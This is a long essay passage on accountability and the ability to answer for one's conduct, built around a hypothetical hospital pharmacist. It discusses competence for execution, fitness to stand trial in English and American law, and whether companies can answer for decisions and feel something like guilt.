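*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies, who had more experience of the decisions at issue, took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could also encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to. For a hospital pharmacist, those people might be the doctors on the ward rather than the review board.

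Management researchers now often study "felt accountability", meaning an employee's expectation that others will evaluate her and that rewards or penalties will depend on the result. This is sensible to measure because a formal duty to answer has little effect on someone who has never heard of it or who thinks nobody will check. In Angela Hall's (2015) review of this research, some studies linked accountability to job satisfaction, while others linked it to age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals. It was also linked to worse outcomes for employees who had abusive supervisors.

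The laboratory results warrant some caution, since many of the participants were students who had little to lose beyond an awkward conversation. But the low stakes make the results more relevant to the argument about suffering, because the prospect of an awkward conversation was enough to change how people thought, though not always for the better.

### Remembering the crime and understanding the punishment

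Deterrence depends on what the actor can foresee before the act, while censure depends on what she can understand when the consequence arrives, which may be decades later. American courts have had to decide how much understanding is necessary when death row prisoners become seriously ill. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a state may not execute a prisoner who has lost his sanity. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), it explained that the prisoner must have a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him.

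Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985. After a series of strokes he developed vascular dementia, and he said he could no longer remember the killing. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 2017. According to the New York Times, Judge Beverly Martin wrote that a prisoner who is "simply blindly accepting what he has been told" has no rational grasp of why the state is punishing him. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling the same year, under a law that limits when federal courts may overrule state courts. As Justia's *Dunn v. Madison* (2017) explains, no earlier ruling had clearly established that a prisoner is incompetent if he has forgotten his crime but still comprehends crime and punishment as they apply to him.

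Two years later, in *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court could consider the matter without that restriction. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five that forgetting a crime does not by itself rule out execution, because people can understand things they do not remember. No one today remembers the American Civil War, but people can still understand it very well. If your mother tells you that the school sent you home on your first day for hitting a classmate, you can grasp the story without recalling it.

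Memory loss can still contribute to incompetence, because a prisoner who soon forgets whatever he learns about his crime cannot retain the explanation for his sentence. The majority also held that dementia, like delusions, could make a prisoner incompetent, since the test concerns what he understands and not which illness he has. The three dissenting justices objected mainly that Madison's lawyers had changed their argument after the Court agreed to hear the case, and they too thought he was unlikely to have won on memory loss alone. The Court sent the case back to Alabama without deciding whether Madison understood his sentence, and he died in prison in 2020.

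Kagan is convincing about memory. The pharmacist who lost a day's memories in a car crash can read the log, see that she did not ring the doctor and understand why the board has reprimanded her. But Martin was right that a person can repeat an explanation without understanding it. Andre Thomas, a prisoner in Texas, killed his estranged wife and two children in 2004. According to Davis Vanguard's *Texas Urged to Halt Execution of Severely Mentally Ill Inmate* (2026), a court-appointed psychiatrist found that Thomas can state the government's reason for executing him but does not believe it is the real one.

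A judge in South Carolina made a similar distinction in April 2026 when ruling that John Wood, who had killed a state trooper, was not competent to be executed. Davis Vanguard's *South Carolina Judge Rules Death Row Prisoner Incompetent for Execution* (2026) reports that Wood believed that he was immortal, that he had died three times on death row and that the governor had pardoned him. Prosecutors argued that he knew the state was going to execute him and why. All three experts who testified, including the prosecutors' own, thought he did not meet the standard. South Carolina Public Radio's *Judge rules SC inmate who believes he is immortal can’t be executed* (2026) adds that the judge found him unable to communicate effectively with his lawyers. The state's supreme court had not yet reviewed the decision when these reports appeared.

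A prisoner can understand his sentence without agreeing with it. A man who insists that he is innocent, or that the death penalty is barbaric, can still understand what the state accuses him of and what it intends to convey by punishing him.

The Supreme Court gives two reasons for requiring this understanding. Killing someone who cannot understand why he is to die offends humanity, and it has no retributive value, because he cannot appreciate the community's judgment. The second reason resembles Duff's view that censure needs a recipient. But it is weaker evidence about punishment in general, since American law does not end a prison sentence merely because the prisoner has stopped understanding it. The special horror of execution may explain much of the requirement.

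Prisoners also seldom succeed in showing that they lack this understanding. Law360's *Too Mentally Ill To Stand In Court, Texas Inmate Fights On* reports figures from scholars at Cornell University. Between 1986 and mid-2013, 141 prisoners claimed to be incompetent for execution. Courts decided 92 of the claims on their merits, and 21 succeeded.

A finding of incompetence postpones the execution but leaves the conviction in place. ABC News' *Oklahoma death row inmate who killed a bank guard is incompetent* reports that after a judge found the prisoner incompetent, the state attorney general's spokesman told reporters the man would receive treatment so that he might become "competent to pay for his crime". This is a disturbing reason to treat anyone, but the case separates judgment from consequences, since the state can maintain its judgment against a man who does not understand it but cannot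 use his death to communicate that judgment to him.

### Is remorse necessary?

The pharmacist could fully understand a reprimand and still feel no remorse. On the views of blame that Macnamara discusses, a wrongdoer who responds properly to blame feels guilty, and Duff thinks punishment should aim at repentance. The patient's family may want remorse more than a fine. Remorse would suggest that the pharmacist sees the harm as something she did to a person, and would give the family some reason to believe her apology.

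Demanding remorse would be a mistake, though. If she thinks she was right not to telephone, she cannot sincerely feel remorse, and telling the board that she thinks she was right is a way of answering. A board that insisted on remorse would penalise disagreement and reward people who can fake remorse. In *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), the legal scholar Susan Bandes argues that no evidence shows that courts can assess remorse accurately, although a defendant who appears to lack it may receive a much harsher sentence.

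This objection leaves open whether she must at least be capable of remorse. The psychopathic pharmacist who finds doctors tedious may never feel guilty about the clot, but she can acknowledge that she broke the rule, correct the record and ring doctors in future. She has responded to the finding if she changes because the board has shown her what its rule protects. If she changes only because someone is watching, the board has deterred her, and the hospital will need to keep monitoring her.

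The ability to acknowledge a wrong and change therefore seems to be enough, though a person might do only one of these. One pharmacist weeps at the hearing and makes the same mistake a month later. Another disputes the verdict to the end but never again changes a dose without calling first. Patients are safer with the second pharmacist.

Repair does not always require remorse either. An insurer can cover the patient's costs and a colleague can correct the record, but only the pharmacist can explain to the family why she did not ring the doctor and admit that she should have. She can do both truthfully without feeling guilty, though the family might reasonably think it a poor apology.

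## Fitness to stand trial as a legal test of the ability to answer

If there is real doubt about whether a defendant can understand the case and take part in it, a criminal court has to settle the matter, and it may not try him if it finds that he can't. English lawyers call this ability fitness to plead, and American lawyers call it competence to stand trial. Few institutions check so openly whether someone can fill the answering role. A hospital review board, for example, usually assumes that the pharmacist can answer its questions.

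### From muteness to understanding

Medieval English courts could not try a defendant without his consent, which he had to give by saying that he wished to be tried "by God and my country". By the 1300s, if he did not say this, a jury decided whether he was silent out of malice or "by visitation of God", meaning through no fault of his own. According to *Mute by Visitation of God, Competency to Stand Trial* (2024), courts at first kept defendants who were mute of malice in harsh conditions, and by the 1500s had them pressed under iron and stone until they agreed to a trial or died.

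Defendants found mute by visitation of God could still be tried. In 1773 a jury made that finding about Thomas Jones, but his trial went ahead with the help of Fanny Lazarus, who could communicate with him by signs, and the court convicted him of larceny. Such cases support the 2024 article, which disputes the claim in *Unfitness to plead in England and Wales* (Brown, 2019) that these defendants escaped trial as well as pressing, and that modern fitness to plead began with them.

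A lack of understanding could stop a trial. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale wrote that a man who went mad after committing a capital offence should not face the charge while he was mad, because he could not "advisedly plead" to it. In 1756 a jury heard that Robert Ogle, who was charged with murder, could not follow or remember the evidence and would not instruct his lawyer. The jury found him "not of sound mind and memory".

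The leading English case, *R v Pritchard* (1836), involved both problems. Pritchard was deaf, could not speak and faced a capital charge. He pleaded not guilty by making a sign, but the judge told the jury that, to be fit for trial, Pritchard also had to be able to follow the trial and defend himself. The jury found him unfit, and the authorities detained him indefinitely.

### What the tests list

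Later courts added to the *Pritchard* test or replaced it. *Effective participation* (Brookbanks, 2024) sets out the longer list from the Australian case *Presser*, which New Zealand courts also use. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Competency to Stand Trial Research* (Pirelli, Gottdiener and Zapf, 2011) quotes the much shorter American test from *Dusky v. United States*. Every American state has adopted some version of the *Dusky* test.

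| Case | What the defendant must be able to do |
|---|---|
| *Pritchard* (England, 1836) | Plead to the charge; follow the trial well enough to make a proper defence; object to a juror; understand the details of the evidence |
| *Presser* (Australia, 1956) | Understand the charge, and that the trial is an inquiry into whether he did what it alleges; plead and object to jurors; follow the trial in a general sense; understand the main effect of the evidence; choose a defence; give his version of the facts to his lawyer and the court |
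| *Dusky* (United States, 1960) | Consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding; understand the proceedings rationally as well as factually |
| *John M* (England, 2003) | Understand the charges; decide how to plead; object to jurors; instruct his lawyers; follow the proceedings; give evidence in his own defence |

The abilities on these lists are close to those that the elements of accountability seemed to require, such as understanding a demand, giving one's own version and taking questions. The exception is objecting to a juror, which has little to do with answering. Judges arrived at the lists by asking what a fair trial needs, which gives some independent support to the earlier argument that inferred the capacities from the answering role.

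None of the tests requires a defendant to give good answers. Galappathie and Shaw (2019) report in *Reforming fitness to plead and stand trial legislation in England and Wales* that the judge in *John M* told the jury that what a defendant tells his lawyers need not be plausible or reliable, and that he need not be able to see that it is implausible. A defendant also does not have to remember the alleged crime, as the amnesia cases showed.

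### Duff's defendant who falls ill

Suppose the police charge the pharmacist with deliberately killing a patient, and she confesses fully. A month before the trial, a severe stroke leaves her unable to understand the charge or talk to her lawyer. She was sane when she killed him, and the evidence is overwhelming, but an English court is not allowed to try her. Duff (2023) uses a similar case in *What's so special about the criminal trial?* to ask what a trial is for.

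The risk of a wrong verdict doesn't fully explain why courts don't try a defendant who is unfit to stand trial. She might have an alibi or an excuse that nobody else knows about, but Duff points out that the evidence is sometimes conclusive without her help. When it isn't, the court could still try her and tell the jury to consider whether her inability to give evidence leaves a reasonable doubt.

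When an English court finds a defendant unfit to stand trial, a jury can still hear evidence and decide whether she "did the act" that the prosecution alleges. If the jury is not satisfied that she did, it must acquit her. If it is satisfied, the court can send her to hospital, put her under supervision or discharge her, but it cannot convict her. So a court may establish that the pharmacist killed her patient, and may even detain her as a result. Concern for accuracy does not explain why it cannot also convict her.

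The court could convict her without punishing her. So even if it would be wrong to punish someone who cannot understand the punishment, that does not seem to explain why the court may not convict her.

Duff thinks censure explains more. A conviction condemns the defendant as well as stating what she did, and condemning someone who cannot understand the condemnation is a travesty. But this shows only that she must be able to understand the verdict. If a court forbade a lucid defendant to speak or call witnesses, she could still understand its censure, but her trial would have gone badly wrong.

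According to Duff, the missing element is that a trial calls the defendant to answer. The pharmacist must first answer to the charge by pleading guilty or not guilty. If the prosecution then presents strong enough evidence, she has a case to answer and needs to raise a reasonable doubt. If it proves that she killed the patient, she has to answer for the killing by justifying it, excusing it or accepting the court's censure. When a court convicts someone, it therefore claims both that she committed the crime and that she failed to give an answer that would clear her. Duff argues that a person does not fail to do something if she lacks the capacity to do it, so after the pharmacist's stroke, the court could not truthfully claim that she had failed to answer.

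This last step seems right. A student who was in a coma on the day of an exam answered none of the questions, but no sensible examiner would say he got them wrong.

### Does procedure only serve the truth?

Duff's opponents hold that a trial aims at a true verdict and that defendants have procedural rights because these make a true verdict more likely. On this view, a court acts wrongly if it denies a defendant a lawyer, because he might be innocent, but if he is guilty, his conviction doesn't wrong him. Duff finds this unacceptable, though he relies partly on his readers sharing that reaction.

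A defender of the opposing view could reply that courts do not know in advance who is guilty. A court that could dispense with the defendant's answer whenever it felt certain would sometimes be wrong. Valerie Hodgson, who had severe learning disabilities, found her father stabbed and confessed to murdering him. Brown reports that a court found her unfit to stand trial and that she spent 14 months in a secure hospital before it emerged that her nephew had killed him. Her case is also a good reason to be wary of the confession in the pharmacist's story.

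This reply is a strong defence of procedural rights, but it does not explain why the law permits a hearing on the facts. If a defendant's participation mattered only because it prevents mistakes, it would matter just as much at a hearing that can end with her detention in hospital.

*Unfit to Plead or Unfit to Testify?* (Owusu-Bempah and Wortley, 2016) discusses a case that fits Duff's account better. Orr, a solicitor on trial for money laundering, gave evidence in his own defence but became too ill for cross-examination. The judge allowed the trial to continue, on condition that the prosecution's closing speech avoided anything Orr had not been able to answer. The jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal accepted that these arrangements had not put him at a disadvantage, but still overturned the conviction. It held that being able to give evidence includes being able to face cross-examination,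 and that the judge, having found Orr unfit for this, had to replace the trial with a hearing on the facts.

The court's decision shows that in English law a defendant who can give his own version of events but cannot deal with questions about it is not yet able to answer. It does not show that Duff is right about what trials are for, because the court was applying a statute.

### A finding of facts without a conviction

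Parliament introduced the hearing on the facts in 1991, after Hodgson's case and that of Glen Pearson, a deaf man with a learning disability who had allegedly stolen five pounds and three light bulbs. The court's only option was to send Pearson to hospital, and he spent three months in Lincoln Prison because no bed was immediately available. The 1991 Act also allowed courts to order supervision or discharge in most cases. Findings of unfitness rose from 13 in 1990 to 80 in 2000, probably because defence lawyers had less reason to fear them.

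The jury at this hearing decides what the defendant did, but generally not what she intended. According to *UK Perspective on Competency to Stand Trial* (2006), ignoring her state of mind would rule out defences such as self-defence, but a full inquiry into it would amount to the criminal trial she cannot take part in. In *Antoine*, the House of Lords compromised by letting the jury consider mistake, accident or self-defence if there is objective evidence of it.

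A jury could therefore find that the pharmacist gave the patient ten times the proper dose without deciding whether she meant to kill him. The House of Lords later held that a finding on the facts is neither a conviction nor evidence of guilt, and that the prosecution can resume if the defendant recovers.

### Being unable to answer and refusing to

In England, an Act of 1772 replaced the practice of pressing silent defendants under weights with automatic conviction for anyone who was "mute of malice", meaning silent by choice. Since 1827, courts have instead entered a plea of not guilty for such defendants and gone on with the trial. A trial therefore stops if the defendant is unable to answer, but not if the defendant refuses to.

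The right to silence seems to conflict with Duff's view that a trial calls the defendant to answer, since the pharmacist may sit through hers without saying a word. Duff replies that in a decently just society, people facing well-supported charges owe their fellow citizens an answer, even if they are innocent. This duty is civic, not legal, so others may criticise her silence, but the state may not compel her to speak.

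Duff gives two reasons for not making the duty to answer a legal one. Some defendants reject the court's authority on principle, and even entering a plea would mean recognising it. A legal duty would also give officials more power over people who are already under pressure, and officials could easily abuse that power.

This reply seems to succeed, because people often question someone who is free not to answer. But the right to silence gives a choice only to defendants who are able to answer.

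Since 1994, English law has allowed juries to hold it against a defendant if she does not give evidence, unless her physical or mental condition makes it undesirable for her to testify. Owusu-Bempah and Wortley think judges have applied this exception too narrowly. A defendant may be fit to stand trial but have a condition that would make her a poor witness, and the jury may then mistake her silence for evasion. Any forum that draws conclusions from silence can make the same mistake.

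### How often defendants are unfit, and whether they recover

Pirelli and colleagues pooled 68 American and Canadian studies of competence to stand trial, covering 26,139 people. In the 59 samples that allowed an estimate, an average of 27.5 per cent were incompetent, with a range from 7 to 70 per cent. Most of these people were defendants already referred for assessment, so the rate among all defendants must be far lower. In the English Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, it is about 0.1 per cent. That figure includes only formal findings, so it would exclude anyone whose difficulties nobody noticed.

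About two-thirds of the incompetent defendants had a psychotic disorder, compared with 22 per cent of the competent ones. Psychosis is therefore strong evidence of incompetence, but a person can have psychosis and still be able to take part in a trial, or be unable to for some other reason.

When American courts find a defendant incompetent, they often order treatment and teaching intended to restore his competence. *An Assessment of the Quality of Competence Restoration Research* (2024) identified 76 studies of this process in hospitals. Of the 39 that measured how many people regained competence, 32 reported rates above 50 per cent, and the rates ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. But 55 of the 76 studies followed one group over time with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the recovery was due to the programme. The reviewers rated only eight studies as good. In 2020, Pirelli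 and Zapf tried to pool the restoration research but gave up because the studies were so poor. According to Palo Alto University's *Are we restoring competency, competently?*, researchers do not know how useful the standard assessment tools are in competence restoration.

The studies suggest that being unable to answer is often temporary, so it is important to let a trial resume, especially if the defendant wants to clear her name.

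Children can be unfit to stand trial without being ill. In *Juveniles' Competence to Stand Trial*, Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues (2003) compared 927 adolescents in detention and in the community with 466 young adults in jails and in the community. They tested how well participants could understand a trial, give their lawyers relevant information and apply what they knew to their own situation. The MacArthur Foundation reports that 11- to 13-year-olds did significantly worse than 14- and 15-year-olds, who did significantly worse than 16- and 17-year-olds.

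Low intelligence increased the risk of serious impairment, which affected about half of those in the youngest group who had low test scores. Those aged 15 and under were also less likely than young adults to recognise risks and think about long-term consequences, according to the *MacArthur competence study* (2014), a summary of the research. A boy of 12 deciding whether to confess to the police, for example, may understand every word of the question but give little thought to how his answer will affect him next year. Treatment can't restore an ability he has not yet developed, though teaching and time may help him acquire it.

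### Moyle and the cognitive test

The strongest criticism of the English test is that it measures whether a defendant can understand and communicate, but not whether he can reason about his own case. Moyle, who had paranoid schizophrenia, kicked a man outside a pub, and the man died three weeks later. Galappathie and Shaw report that Moyle believed the court had already decided he would be "hung, drawn and quartered". He thought one of the psychiatrists assessing him was conspiring with the police and the courts, and he was afraid to tell even his own lawyers about his mental health. In 2008 the Court of Appeal nevertheless held that he had been fit to plead.

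Moyle could understand a question and put an answer into words, but it is much less clear that he could recognise the trial as an attempt to hear his side. If answering means recognising a demand for reasons and responding to it, he seems to have lacked part of the ability, even though he passed the fitness test.

But a sane dissident may also believe that a court has decided his case in advance, and he may be right, yet he is clearly able to answer. Presumably he differs from Moyle because he would reconsider if the court began to acquit people like him, while no evidence would have persuaded Moyle. To detect this difference, a test has to cover how defendants form their beliefs, as *Dusky* does to some extent by requiring "rational" understanding.

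A drawback of a more demanding test is that it denies more people a trial. In an earlier case, *Robertson*, the judges decided that delusions should not deprive a man of his right to be tried if he understood the proceedings. Brown describes an even higher threshold in Duff's earlier work, which would require defendants to grasp the moral and emotional significance of what they did. She doubts that many defendants, with or without a mental disorder, could meet it. It might exclude the psychopathic pharmacist, even though she could explain her conduct and take questions about it. Duff's argument about failing to answer does not require so high a threshold, because the pharmacist can offer a defence.

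### Effective participation and support

The Law Commission's *Unfitness to Plead* (2016) proposed that courts ask whether a defendant has the capacity to participate effectively in a trial, taking account of any help available. This test would cover decision-making as well as understanding, which might well have changed the result in Moyle's case. A separate test would allow some defendants who could not cope with a full trial to plead guilty. The Law Commission considers a full trial best for everyone if it can be fair, and would remove a defendant from it only as a last resort.

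The idea of effective participation comes from European human rights law. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that an English court had denied a fair trial to SC, an 11-year-old boy with a significant intellectual disability, even though he had counted as fit to plead. The European Court held that a defendant needs a broad understanding of the trial and of what he stands to lose, if necessary with the help of an interpreter, lawyer, social worker or friend. New Zealand courts have adopted a similar standard, and one judge there warned that a defendant may appear to take part while being "nothing more than a bystander".

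England had not made the change by 2023, when Duff noted that the government had not yet enacted the Law Commission's proposals. The *Pritchard* criteria, as later cases had restated them, therefore still applied. Brookbanks wrote in 2024 that even New Zealand had no agreed account of what effective participation includes.

Disability-rights campaigners object to excluding anyone from trial as unfit. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Brown reports that some writers conclude that states should abolish findings of unfitness. Most people found unfit have mental disabilities, and for much of the rule's history the finding led to indefinite detention, so people with such disabilities have reason to distrust a rule that is supposed to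 protect them.

The objection is a good reason to offer defendants support before excluding them from trial. Thomas Jones could answer in 1773 because Fanny Lazarus understood his signs. Courts today can allow regular breaks, require short, simple questions, and appoint an intermediary, often a speech and language therapist, to help a defendant understand and reply. Someone who fails the test without this help may pass with it, as long as the helper conveys the defendant's own answers rather than composing them.

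Such help is not always available. The Court of Appeal thought that the judge in Orr's case should at least have considered an intermediary, but Owusu-Bempah and Wortley point out that intermediaries for defendants were hard to find and fund. New guidance in 2016 had also restricted their appointment to rare cases.

Abolishing the test is harder to defend. The Law Commission accepts that a very small number of defendants will never be able to participate effectively, whatever support they receive. If a court tried the pharmacist after her stroke, it would treat her like other defendants only in name, because they could reply to the charge and she could not.

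## Companies and other organisations in the answering role

Suppose the patient's family complains about the hospital as well as the pharmacist. They ask why the hospital's software does not alert the doctor when a pharmacist changes a dose. The hospital has no brain to understand the question with. Its employees can understand it, but the family asked for the hospital's reasons, and it is not obvious that an employee can give any reasons except her own.

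### Pettit's three conditions

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that organisations can be responsible in their own right. He sets out three conditions that make any agent, human or not, fit to be held responsible for a choice:

1. The agent faces a significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the value of its options.
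3. It has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

The conditions about judgment and control closely resemble Wallace's normative competence.

A hospital that can spend its money on dose alerts or on a larger car park faces a significant choice. Pettit argues that it can also judge the options, because a group can form a judgment on anything its members can put to a vote. A committee can vote on whether a practice is unfair to patients as easily as on whether it is expensive. Many organisations could put questions of fairness on the agenda but never do.

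It is harder to show that a hospital has control, because everything it does is done by some employee, who seems to be the one in control. Pettit compares this with water boiling in a closed flask. When the flask cracks, some particular molecule has struck the glass at a weak point, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that one molecule or another would. Similarly, a hospital can arrange its training and checks so that someone will ring the doctor, whoever is on duty. The hospital controls whether its pharmacists generally make such calls, even though each pharmacist controls whether she makes a particular call.

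The comparison is persuasive only if the organisation has such arrangements. A shell company that owns one ship and has no staff is a legal person, but unlike the hospital, it relies on somebody else to make all its judgments.

Pettit's conditions concern the organisation's abilities when it made the choice. To answer for the choice later, it also needs reasons that a forum can examine.

### The discursive dilemma

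Suppose a committee of three considered the alerts a year before the accident. All three agreed that the hospital should buy them if and only if unannounced dose changes were a serious danger and alerts would prevent most of the harm. They voted as follows.

| Member | Are unannounced changes a serious danger? | Would alerts prevent most of the harm? | Should the hospital buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
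| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent, even though each member's votes are consistent. If the committee goes by the last column, the hospital will have no alerts and no good answer for the family. The nurse can say alerts don't work, and the accountant can say there was little danger, but the committee rejected each claim by two votes to one.

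Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. The committee could instead vote only on the two reasons and let those votes decide the purchase. The hospital would then buy the alerts and could explain why, although two of the three members think it should not have bought them. If the committee also voted on a third reason, such as whether the hospital can afford the alerts, the hospital could buy them even though no member wanted to. This would happen if each member rejected a different reason, because every reason would still pass by two votes to one.

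Even careful voting rules can produce this problem. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that, when a group judges two propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal influence, and settles each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. Voting only on the reasons avoids inconsistency because the group then derives the conclusion from those votes instead of voting on it separately.

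Most organisations face the dilemma across a series of decisions. The committee might decide in January that unannounced changes are dangerous, in March that alerts work, and in June whether to buy them. *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (Shoemaker 2019) explains why Pettit expects groups to follow their earlier judgments. A group that ignored them would become incoherent, and outsiders could not predict its actions or trust its statements. The committee could instead reopen its January decision. Either way, it has to keep track of what it has accepted and defend or revise it, even where its members personally disagree.

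List and Pettit conclude in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a group is an agent with attitudes of its own. Even if a sceptic is right that "the hospital's reasons" is shorthand for some votes and a rule for combining them, nobody could work out the hospital's position on the alerts by asking what most of the committee thinks about buying them. The answering role requires only that the hospital can form, keep and revise such a position, whether or not we say that it has a mind.

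### Who faces the forum

Even if the hospital has reasons of its own, the family still needs someone to talk to. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who should answer when many people contributed to what an organisation did, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

The forum can call the organisation itself to account. Courts often do this because they then don't have to work out which official did what, and because it suits decisions made by a committee as a whole. But guilty individuals may escape attention, and the penalty may fall on people who did nothing wrong. A fine on a public hospital, for example, may come out of the money for treating patients. This may be one reason why most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability when Bovens wrote in 2007. Only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government.

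Alternatively, the head of the organisation can answer for everyone, as ministers traditionally do for their departments. The forum then knows whom to summon, and the head usually has the authority to put things right. She can question her managers, who can question their own staff, so each manager is both an actor towards those above and a forum for those below. But the hospital's chief executive may never have heard of the patient, and the people who made the mistake can avoid answering for it themselves. Bovens observes that moral objections to this arrangement tend to arise at the judgment stage. It is reasonable to expect the chief executive to find out what happened and explain it, but less reasonable to dismiss her for a dose she knew nothing about.

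A forum can also hold any member answerable for the whole organisation. This is quick but usually unfair. Bovens mentions the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where a director who ordered secret accounts would be in a very different position from a statistician who only processed data. He thinks the approach suits small bodies that decide together, such as some cabinets. Their members, unlike a hospital porter, usually have a chance to object to a decision or resign over it.

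Finally, each member can answer for their own part. Bovens considers this by far the fairest approach, and professional tribunals use it. But it requires a lot of investigation and can miss what went wrong. If the committee rejected the alerts by voting on the conclusion, each member could give a good account of her own vote, and the family would still not know why the hospital had accepted the case for alerts but not bought them.

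Pettit discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because English law then required proof that some sufficiently senior individual was guilty of the crime. Pettit argues that in such cases we should hold the organisation responsible, as well as any individuals who were at fault. Otherwise, he says, people could organise themselves so that they caused harm for which nobody bore much responsibility.

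A forum can choose more than one of the four. The family could ask the hospital about the missing alerts and the pharmacist about the telephone call, and neither answer would replace the other.

### What a spokesperson does

The hospital sends its medical director to meet the family. If she tells them that she always wanted alerts, she is giving her own opinion. She gives the hospital's reason if she says that the committee rejected alerts because doctors were already ignoring the ones they had, and she can say this truthfully even if she thinks the reason was a bad one.

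People in organisations often reason from the organisation's commitments rather than their own. *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) describes an imaginary chemical manufacturer, Acme, which is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. When Acme's directors vote on a new product, they can ask what follows from these commitments, so a director who cares deeply about rivers may vote to weaken the company's environmental policy.

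The medical director can report an organisation's reasons, unlike the technician who spoke for the infusion pump. Her account is the hospital's if the hospital authorised her to give it, if it states the reasons that actually decided the matter, and if the hospital will stand by it or openly correct it. The last condition matters because giving a reason commits the hospital in other cases. If the hospital's reason was that doctors ignore alerts, the family can ask why it bought a different set of alerts for the children's ward.

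Without access to the committee's records, the medical director might offer the best justification she can think of. The family would be in the same position as a board listening to the pharmacist who pressed the wrong key and defended the dose anyway. Press offices could easily make this mistake, since they employ people who are good at composing justifications.

A rule in American civil courts reduces the risk. A party to a lawsuit can summon a company to give evidence, and the company must choose one or more people to testify on its behalf. These witnesses must testify to what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so they can't just answer that they weren't there, and they often have to read files and interview colleagues beforehand.

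A spokesperson can also accurately state an official reason that is a pretence. According to *Corporate Sincerity*, a company is sincere when the values its statement is meant to express actually operate in the company and guide the statement. A forum can check this to some extent. If the medical director says the hospital puts safety first, the family can ask for evidence of what the hospital has spent on safety and whether it listens to staff who report errors.

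### When staff leave and firms merge

By the time of the complaint, all three committee members may have left. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people bring in ideas and move on before anyone carries them out or discovers that they don't work. If only individuals could answer, a forum would have to track down the three former members. They could explain their votes, but they could no longer speak for the hospital or promise that it would change.

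The hospital is in much the same position as the pharmacist who lost her memory of the day in question. It can rely on records, and its present managers can accept the old decision as the hospital's and defend or disown it. But minutes that record only "alerts: not approved" will not help them much, because they leave out the reasons. An organisation that expects to answer for its decisions therefore has to write down its reasons while the people who made those decisions are still there.

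A merger can transfer a company's liability without transferring its ability to explain what it did. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Portuguese company that had absorbed another company before the authorities fined the absorbed company for breaches of employment law. The court held that the surviving company must pay such a fine. Otherwise a company could escape a penalty by merging before it was imposed. But if the new owner has dismissed the old managers and deleted their files, it can pay the fine and perhaps apologise, but it cannot explain why they acted as they did. A forum could reasonably hold the deletion against the new owner, since that was its own conduct.

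### No body to kick

Gomez-Jara (2020) traces the famous complaint that corporations have "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked" to Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge and politician. Because a company has no body, some consequences, such as imprisonment, are impossible. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes several obstacles to deterring companies, but argues that the law must still punish the firm as well as the individual who made the decision.

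One obstacle to deterring companies with fines, which Coffee called the deterrence trap, is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm can gain £1 million by breaking the law and has a one in twenty chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed £20 million to make the crime unprofitable on average, and a firm worth £10 million cannot pay that. Large fines can also hurt employees and customers. Coffee therefore considered adverse publicity and an "equity fine", in which the company hands over new shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders lose part of their stake, but the company keeps the money it needs to pay its staff. He also discussed putting companies on probation and asked whether an organisation could be rehabilitated.

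These measures can work on a company, even though it has no body, because they can set back its goals and it can change its procedures. The earlier argument about suffering suggested that consequences work only if something matters to the actor. Profit or a good reputation can matter to a company in the sense that its decisions depend on them.

### Can a company feel guilty?

The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) quotes the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, who thinks blaming a corporation makes no more sense than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen. But a company, unlike a dagger or a pen, may be able to change its policy after a complaint. It might still be unable to respond to blame as a person does. According to Shoemaker, the philosopher Michael McKenna doubts that companies can be morally responsible because they lack the emotional capacities needed to understand resentment and respond to it.

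Björnsson and Hess reply that the important thing about guilt is what it does. A guilty person believes that she did wrong, attends to it, tries to make amends and becomes disposed to change, and she does this because she did wrong, not just to improve her reputation. They argue that a company can be in a state that has the same functions. LeBar (2019) points out that, on their view, the company itself must have the relevant properties, not just the people in it.

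In one example, a company called Acme is accused of polluting a river. After a preliminary investigation, the board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of assessing the damage. Employees gradually become more careful, with their colleagues' encouragement. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought that Acme was innocent. The response also need not be a calculated attempt to protect Acme's image, since Acme may have a standing policy of compensating people it has harmed, even at a cost.

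Björnsson and Hess consider the objection that guilt has to hurt. They reply that a company trying to change its values will fall into internal conflict, a disruption it wants to avoid, and that this conflict can satisfy the demand for retribution as well as pain can. This seems to me their weakest reply, because people who want a wrongdoer to suffer are unlikely to settle for a difficult reorganisation. They are more convincing when they deny that the blame must belong to the chief executive instead of the company. If one person hires another to do something wrong, we often blame both, so we can blame both a company and the people who run it.

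They claim that if a company can have its own beliefs and intentions, it can also have something that plays the same role as guilt. They accept that some readers will find this implausible enough to reject corporate agency altogether.

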